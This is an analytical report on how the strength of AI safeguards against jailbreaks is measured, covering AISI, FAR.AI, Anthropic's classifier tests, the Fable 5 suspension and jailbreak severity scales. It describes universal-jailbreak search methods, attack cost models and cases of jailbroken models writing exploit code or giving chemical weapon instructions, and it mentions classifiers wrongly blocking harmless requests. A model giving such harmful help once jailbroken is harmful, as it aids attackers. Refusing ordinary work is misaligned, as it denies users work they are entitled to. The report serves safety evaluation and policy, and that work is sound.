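MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, applies widely known jailbreaks to a system and measures how much its rate of acceptable answers drops. It calls this drop the resilience gap and sorts results into five grades. The gap is easy to compare between systems, but a system that falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, even though the first system gives far more harmful answers. The test also uses attacks that the developer has had time to prepare for.

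An attack success rate is more informative when testers show how it changes with the attacker's budget. OpenAI does this for GPT-5.6's refusal training, with the other safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive.

### Five steps from requirement to decision

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. They have five steps.

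1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions. A policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. The developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest effective over time.
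3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. The developer plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes a justification. AISI recommends showing it to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

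A developer who ran the red-team exercise before writing the requirement could specify an attacker weak enough for the safeguards to pass. For instance, if an expert broke the safeguards in seven hours, the developer could decide afterwards that they were only meant to stop novices.

AISI sets no pass mark, so a developer can follow all five steps while setting itself a very modest requirement. The main protection against this is the outside criticism in the last step. Estimating the risk from other attackers based on an expert's seven hours also requires further argument, which the principles don't provide.

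### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

In early 2025 Anthropic reported on two large attack exercises against its Constitutional Classifiers. The first was a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a model protected by an early version of the classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. By Anthropic's estimate, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody succeeded. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

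Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week in February 2025 and reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged one person's method to be a universal jailbreak.

The formula for tests without failures has an equivalent for hours. If every hour of attack has the same small chance of success, $T$ hours without success give a 95% lower bound on the average time needed:

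$$\text{average time} \ge \frac{T}{-\ln 0.05} \approx \frac{T}{3}$$

For the bounty, this gives about 1,000 hours, but it assumes that all hours are equal, which is doubtful. The participants averaged about 16 hours each, so an attack that needs two months of uninterrupted work by one person would probably never turn up in such an exercise. An hour of work by an amateur is also not equivalent to an hour by a specialist who has broken similar systems before.

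The demonstration's successful jailbreak refuted the claim that nobody could find a universal jailbreak, but the thousands of hours spent on attacks supported a weaker claim, that members of the public rarely find one. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, Anthropic deployed the classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. UK AISI also attacked them and worked with Anthropic to fix what it found. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation can make old figures for human effort misleading, since a computer may do in an afternoon what once took an expert several weeks.

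### A 40-fold rise in expert effort

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attacks on two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's expert red-teamers tried to get each model to answer requests about biological misuse. They broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new attack that broke the later model. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks and performed about equally well.

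The size of the change is uncertain because it is based on one attack on each model. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were constant from hour to hour, a 40-fold difference between two attacks would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio of average times anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Experts' working times probably vary less than this assumption implies. The better evidence of improvement is that public attacks worked on the earlier model, but AISI had to invent one for the later model.

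Xander Davies, of AISI's red team, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer could therefore make a model seem well protected by publishing only its result for biology.

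UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It also found that more capable models were not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes improvements in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, so a newer and more capable model needs its own test.

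AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours, and warns that its measure does not establish whether a novice could understand the answers. Davies reports that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever developers made progress. If the team becomes twice as fast at breaking models, a safeguard that takes it seven hours to break is stronger than an earlier one that also took seven hours.

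### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how a test result can fail to apply to the product people use. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six hours therefore apply to the safeguards before these updates. The updates may have helped a great deal, but the claim that the final version resists such attacks has not been independently checked and is, in Srivastava's terms, Unresolved.

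AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before its launch in July 2026. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as searching for software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests.

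OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. This was a judgement rather than a measurement. The repeated successes support it, because later rounds should have taken longer or failed if each repair had removed the underlying weakness.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Effort alone is weak evidence of a safeguard's strength. A reader would also need to know what the search found and how long it ran after the last repair without finding anything.

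### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against several companies' models in June and July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources. These blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The attacks were static, meaning nobody adjusted them in response to a model's answers.

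Each domain had 72 harmful requests, and testing all 1,500 attacks on every request was impractical. The researchers therefore tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if at least four succeeded. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, and those that succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the initial screen about 97% of the time, so the screening should have missed few universal jailbreaks.

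| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert did best in the same domains as the random search, which suggests that a random search that takes little effort can show where skilled attackers are likely to succeed.

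The results also show that testing only plain requests can miss differences in how well models resist attack. FAR.AI sent all 360 requests ten times to each model without any attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer to only one request, so this test would have rated them equal. When FAR.AI attacked the models, it found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

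FAR.AI also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

### Why the biology result is uncertain

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, probably because their developers' safeguards are strongest for biology. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok's service blocked more than 80% of them before the model could answer, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%.

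The grading may also have contributed. FAR.AI used three automated graders and counted an answer as harmful only if all three agreed. Human review of the disagreements showed that this rule missed 23.6% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. At those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests, on average, to record a success rate of 75%.

The graders missed a third of harmful answers in biology. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the threshold. The miss rate must have been lower for some attacks, since the expert's ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 reached the threshold. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11.4% of harmful answers.

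FAR.AI's graders also did not check whether the answers were accurate. FAR.AI cites research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less accurate, and it plans to test this directly in later editions.

### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 searching for attacks on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 searching for attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to check that it is reliable. FAR.AI therefore also modelled an attacker who tries the candidates in random order and stops at the first confirmed success.

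This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the others on 103 requests in all. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation. FAR.AI wanted at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that works exactly 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time:

$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 103$$

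The expected cost is then

$$c \times \left[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times d$$

$c$ is the average price of a request, and $s$ is the share of candidates that pass the screen. $V$ is the number of candidates, and $W$ is the sum of each candidate's probability of passing both stages, so $V/W$ is the average number of candidates the attacker has to try.

The factor $d$ corrects for near-duplicates. Ten jailbreaks that are variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones. If ten equally good jailbreaks each share half their building blocks with each of the others, they count as 1.8 distinct jailbreaks, and $d$ is 5.5.

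Suppose a request costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, the attacker has to try 50 on average, and $d$ is 2. The expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50. Without the screen it would be about $515. FAR.AI found a similar saving in its own data. Across the five domains, screening reduced the median cost from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

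The two methods can give very different costs. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards at $24, while the modelled attacker would pay $206. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, although the full results include no universal jailbreak for biology.

These prices exclude the cost of building the tools, because FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its toolkit. They also exclude working time, so a $58 jailbreak and a seven-hour jailbreak are not directly comparable. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

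### What "above $14,200" means

If a search finds nothing, $W$ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI therefore replaces $W$ with 3, the same 3 as in the bound of roughly $3/n$ for tests without a failure. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, at most about 0.3% of the pool is likely to be, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

This is a bound on the average, and some attackers would need fewer tries. If exactly 0.3% of the pool were universal, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within 35 tries. The pool is also huge. If only 0.1% of a pool of 100 million combinations were universal, that pool would contain 100,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

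The $14,200 figure seems to assume an attacker who spends more than necessary. FAR.AI gives the same figure for an attacker who screens candidates with eight requests and for one who tests every candidate on all 103. By FAR.AI's formula, if almost every candidate failed the screen, the screening attacker would pay about 8/103 as much, or $1,100. That is still more than any finite amount the same attacker would pay to break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap is much smaller than the hundredfold difference in FAR.AI's announcement.

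The bound also applies only to random searches among these building blocks, not to attacks adapted to the model's responses. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested can reliably get practical help in the five domains. The standard relies on defences that developers have publicly described and already use in their products.

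According to FAR.AI, a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection, because competitors already stop the same attacks. Passing doesn't establish that a model is secure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and other kinds of misuse. This asymmetry is sensible because one reliable attack refutes a claim of resistance, while 1,500 failed attacks support the claim only for attackers who use similar methods.

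Some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards to match a weaker rival. Under FAR.AI's standard, by contrast, once several companies have deployed a defence, that is a reason to expect it from the others. FAR.AI recommends checks on a model's reasoning and internal values, separate filters for requests and replies, and tests that combine attacks.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would work well as a cheap way to exclude weak products but badly as a certificate, especially if developers trained their safeguards on the published types of attack. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, so claims to meet it should include the version number.

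### Two findings about GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found one in every round of testing. Both results can be right.

One possible reason is that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses between the two tests. It published the system card on July 9, after taking measures against AISI's attacks, and FAR.AI tested the released model the following week. The two teams therefore attacked different configurations. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the versions that AISI broke would show how much the repairs mattered.

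The repairs are probably only part of the explanation. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and sent them as ordinary chat messages through the public service, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. AISI's experts had early access and several rounds to learn about the safeguards. Their jailbreaks also had to work throughout long tasks, which is harder than getting answers to separate questions. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found nothing, while AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak, although it again did so before OpenAI's updates.

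Both results are worth publishing because few criminals have AISI's skills or its relationship with OpenAI. FAR.AI's attacker resembles someone who collects jailbreaks from the internet and tries them one after another, and there are probably many more people like that than experts. But once an expert shares a universal jailbreak, those people can use it too, however hard it was to find.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol without attacking it. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. FAR.AI got no harmful answers to its 72 plain biology requests, but it used different prompts and counted harmful answers, while SecureBio counted refusals. A model can respond without refusing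 and still give a vague, harmless answer, so SecureBio's figure doesn't mean that the model gave harmful help on the other 34% of prompts. It is still a reason not to treat FAR.AI's biology result as settled.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacker | Result | Claim the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, released version | Tries prepared attacks and does not adapt them | No universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks | Supports resistance to common attacks and their combinations |
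| AISI, versions before launch | Experts with early access and several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some within hours | Refutes resistance to skilled teams for those versions |
| SecureBio, limited release | Asks high-risk questions without an attack | 66% refused | Refutes a claim that the model refuses nearly all such questions |

If a rating of GPT-5.6 Sol did not specify an attacker, OpenAI could cite FAR.AI's result to defend a high grade, and a critic could cite AISI's to demand a low one. Specifying the attacker removes most of this disagreement, but only another attack on the released version can settle whether AISI's experts could still break it within hours.

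## What use in the field shows, and when a rating lapses

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can attack the version people use, for months if they want. Before Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users can quickly exceed that total. If a model had 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent four hours attacking it, that would add up to 8,000 hours.

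Users also connect the model to tools, documents and instructions that no tester thought of. Some users keep trying after the model refuses, and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the public tracker that the testing company Gray Swan used to find this.

### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

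Testers know about every attack in a test because they made it. A developer watching real use knows only about the misuse that its monitoring catches or that somebody reports. Suppose each successful misuse has a probability $d$ of coming to the developer's attention, and successes occur independently. A year without a recorded incident then gives a 95% upper bound on the expected number of successes, $\lambda$:

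$$e^{-\lambda d} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{d} \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

If the developer notices no successful attacks in a year, the upper bound on how many occurred is about three if it would notice nine in ten, but about 300, or nearly one a day, if it would notice only one in a hundred.

Planted cases give an estimate of $d$, but only for misuse that resembles them. The value of $d$ is probably lower than average for the successful misuse that matters most, because a request worded well enough to get past a company's classifiers may also get past its monitor.

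A quiet year may also mean that few people tried. Srivastava writes the expected loss from misuse as a product:

$$E[L_M] = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt, controls}) \times E[S \mid \text{success}]$$

Only the middle factor describes the safeguards, and we cannot separate it from the first using the record of incidents. The first factor also changes in response to the safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to another. A model with a reputation for strong safeguards may therefore have a clean record partly because attackers have gone elsewhere, and they may come back if somebody publishes a jailbreak for it.

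Outside reports sometimes reveal misuse. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Such reports establish that the attackers in a threat model exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many succeed.

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak technique can search its records of past conversations to see who has already used it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study and counter jailbreaks, and says the policy has real drawbacks with customers. A search of 30 days of data cannot find someone who last used the technique two months ago.

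Field use is much better evidence of how a safeguard handles harmless requests than of how it handles harmful ones. People who are wrongly blocked usually complain, and Anthropic says many Fable 5 users did. A month of use can therefore show fairly reliably that a safeguard is too strict, but it doesn't settle whether the safeguard stops enough harmful requests.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

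On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

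On Friday, June 12, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both models, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and says the letter contained no details of the security concern.

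Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same day. It said that testers had found no universal jailbreak, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

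Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and ran the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that users are notified before a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how much false alarms increased.

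The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The order ended after 18 days, and users had Fable 5 back after 19. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* round this to two and three weeks respectively.

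### A bypass that may not have been a failure

Anthropic's defence depends on setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. Somebody who gets slightly past a classifier then reaches only harmless or borderline help. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon finding falls inside it.

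The design is sensible, but it makes failures hard for outsiders to judge. A blocked request looks like one the company considers dangerous, so bypassing the block looks like a dangerous failure. Only someone who knows where the margin ends can tell whether it is one, and Anthropic did not publish a detailed list of what its classifiers should block until after the model's return.

The Amazon report refutes the claim that nobody can get past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic never made that claim. The report does not refute the claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI also found none when it searched in July. A third possible claim, that the safeguards keep attackers from getting any help they could not get elsewhere, still holds if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The government did not say in its letter which claim it considered refuted, so it and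 Anthropic could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about whether to withdraw it.

Most of the evidence that the finding was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from that conclusion. Techzine agrees that the finding was minor but says it knows very little about the specifics. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

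An agreed scale would probably have shortened the argument, because everyone would have known to test first whether weaker models could do the same. It would not have settled when a government should act. That requires a rule for how severe a failure must be to justify withdrawing a product, and how quickly the developer must repair less severe ones. Without such a rule, a company can pass all its own tests and still have its product suddenly withdrawn. Techzine links the episode to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

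### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

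An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the useful answers has gained less. Breadth is how many targets or types of attack the technique works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

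Two of these criteria concern different skills, the skill needed to carry out a jailbreak and the skill needed to use what it produces. A jailbreak simple enough for anybody to type might produce help that only an experienced hacker could use. Another might take great skill with language models to carry out but produce a finished attack that a beginner could use.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model has revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

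*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. An example of a database attack found in any tutorial is CJS-0.

A jailbreak's level can fall over time because the scale compares it with existing tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been a large gain for an attacker. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

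By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding also gave no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted this scale just after that finding had led to the loss of a product for 19 days. The criterion can still be sound, because one more copy of a tool adds little danger if every attacker already has it. But someone other than the developer should make the comparison with what attackers already have, since the whole grade can depend on it.

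If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the baseline moves, and jailbreaks of every other model become less severe even though nobody has fixed them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is also for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores four similar criteria from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical.

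| Criterion | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero if existing tools do as well; highest if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 if existing tools do as well; 3 if the model performs about as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability; higher as it works on more targets and tasks | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
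| Ease of use | Higher if the attacker needs less effort and less skill with language models | 0 if a skilled person must steer it; 3 if a novice can automate an attack with it |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; highest if it is public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |

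The Forum's version and Anthropic's draft differ most in how they combine the scores. In the Forum's version, capability gain is both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Anthropic's draft stops scoring at zero gain but otherwise adds the four scores together, so a widely known and easy jailbreak could apparently reach a fairly high level with only a small gain. The Forum's rule seems better at preventing minor jailbreaks from being rated as severe.

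Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the new version. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Business Standard reports that the Forum also plans to try the ratings on different jailbreaks, so nobody yet knows whether two assessors would score the same jailbreak the same way.

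### Grading a failure and grading a safeguard

Both scales grade individual failures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A program with no known flaws gets no score under that system, which could mean that the program is excellent or that nobody has examined it.

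A jailbreak's severity does not by itself show how strong a safeguard is. Suppose experts attack one safeguard for 5,000 hours and find a single jailbreak, rated CJS-3, while a beginner spends an afternoon on another and finds one rated CJS-1. The first safeguard has the worse known failure but may well be the stronger of the two. An assurance level must take into account how long the attackers tried, how skilled they were and which attacks failed, because a severity score covers only the attacks that worked.

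Severity scores could still make a claim about a safeguard more precise. A developer might claim that 1,000 hours of expert attack will produce no jailbreak of CJS-2 or above. A confirmed CJS-3 within that time would refute the claim, but a CJS-0 would not. The developer would have to choose a fixed set of comparison tools when making the claim, because otherwise a refuted claim could become true again as rival products improved.

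Neither scale covers chemical or biological weapons, and the criteria might need different weights for them. A jailbreak's breadth matters in hacking because an attack often takes many different steps. But where a small amount of guidance is enough to cause a catastrophe, a very narrow jailbreak could deserve the top grade.

### Getting a jailbreak to somebody who can fix it

Nobody can grade a jailbreak that the developer never learns about. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued in AI Frontiers that outside researchers often have no safe way to report jailbreaks.

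OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers found to have any definite route for reporting weaknesses. Their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies grade reports by rules that participants can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosure outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

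Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google responds to this sort of criticism by arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme for reporting individual flaws is the wrong tool. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, only a single bad answer. Even if repairs take as long as Google says, a company would still want to know which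 attacks work.

Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism. Anyone can now report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other developers what they find, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and covers only one subject and one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of the suspension, not because hacking is more dangerous than chemical weapons.

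Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired would let criminals use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want confidentiality agreements to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set delay. They also want companies to publish their grading rules and accept reports all year.

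In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish how long repairs took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Developers already share some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum reached an agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to know how much the members use it.

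Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he knows the problem first-hand and stands to gain from more outside testing. His complaint matters for ratings because if researchers can't report what they find, the $d$ in the calculation above falls, and the developer that makes reporting hardest gets the cleanest record. Legal scholars have also warned that companies may avoid documenting risks for fear that the records will help somebody sue them. A rating that gives credit for an absence of reports should therefore depend on whether the developer has a working reporting channel and how many people use it.

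### Evidence with an expiry date

Even good evidence describes the system as it was when tested. Srivastava's R-BED framework records evidence in an Evidence Validity Register, where each entry links a claim to its test results and lists the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and monitoring. Each entry also has an owner, a review date, sometimes a final expiry date, and a list of events that would invalidate the evidence early.

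For each component, the entry states whether the evidence depends on it critically, moderately ("relevant") or only slightly ("peripheral"). When somebody changes a component, the size of the change and the strength of the dependency determine what happens:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
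| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for retest can support the existing release until a stated deadline, but it can't support a new decision, such as opening the model to more users. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim goes back to Unresolved and whoever approved the release has to reconsider it. An approval expires no later than the evidence it depends on.

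The evidence from a red-team exercise on a chemical-weapons classifier, for example, depends critically on the classifier and its threshold, moderately on the assistant behind it, and slightly on the design of the chat window. The developer must retest after even a small retraining of the classifier, and after replacing the assistant with a new generation, which is a major change to a relevant component. A redesigned chat window requires only a review. This way the developer doesn't have to repeat every test after every update, which would be so expensive that the developer would probably stop testing properly.

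Fable 5's new classifier would count as at least a minor change to a critical component. The thousands of hours of attacks before launch tested the safeguards as they were before that change. CAISI's tests of the new version could loosely count as a retest, but Anthropic has not said how long they took or what the testers tried.

The register's main weakness is that developers declare the dependencies themselves. A developer can avoid retests by listing a critical component as peripheral, and only a knowledgeable reviewer would notice. Developers gain nothing by leaving the list blank, because any change larger than a patch then triggers a retest.

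Small changes can also add up. If 30 patches each raised a safeguard's failure rate by 2%, the rate would rise by 81% in total. Yet under the table, none of those patches would affect evidence that listed the component as merely relevant. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and recommends limiting accumulated changes but doesn't propose a number. All the table's defaults are illustrative, and nobody has tested them.

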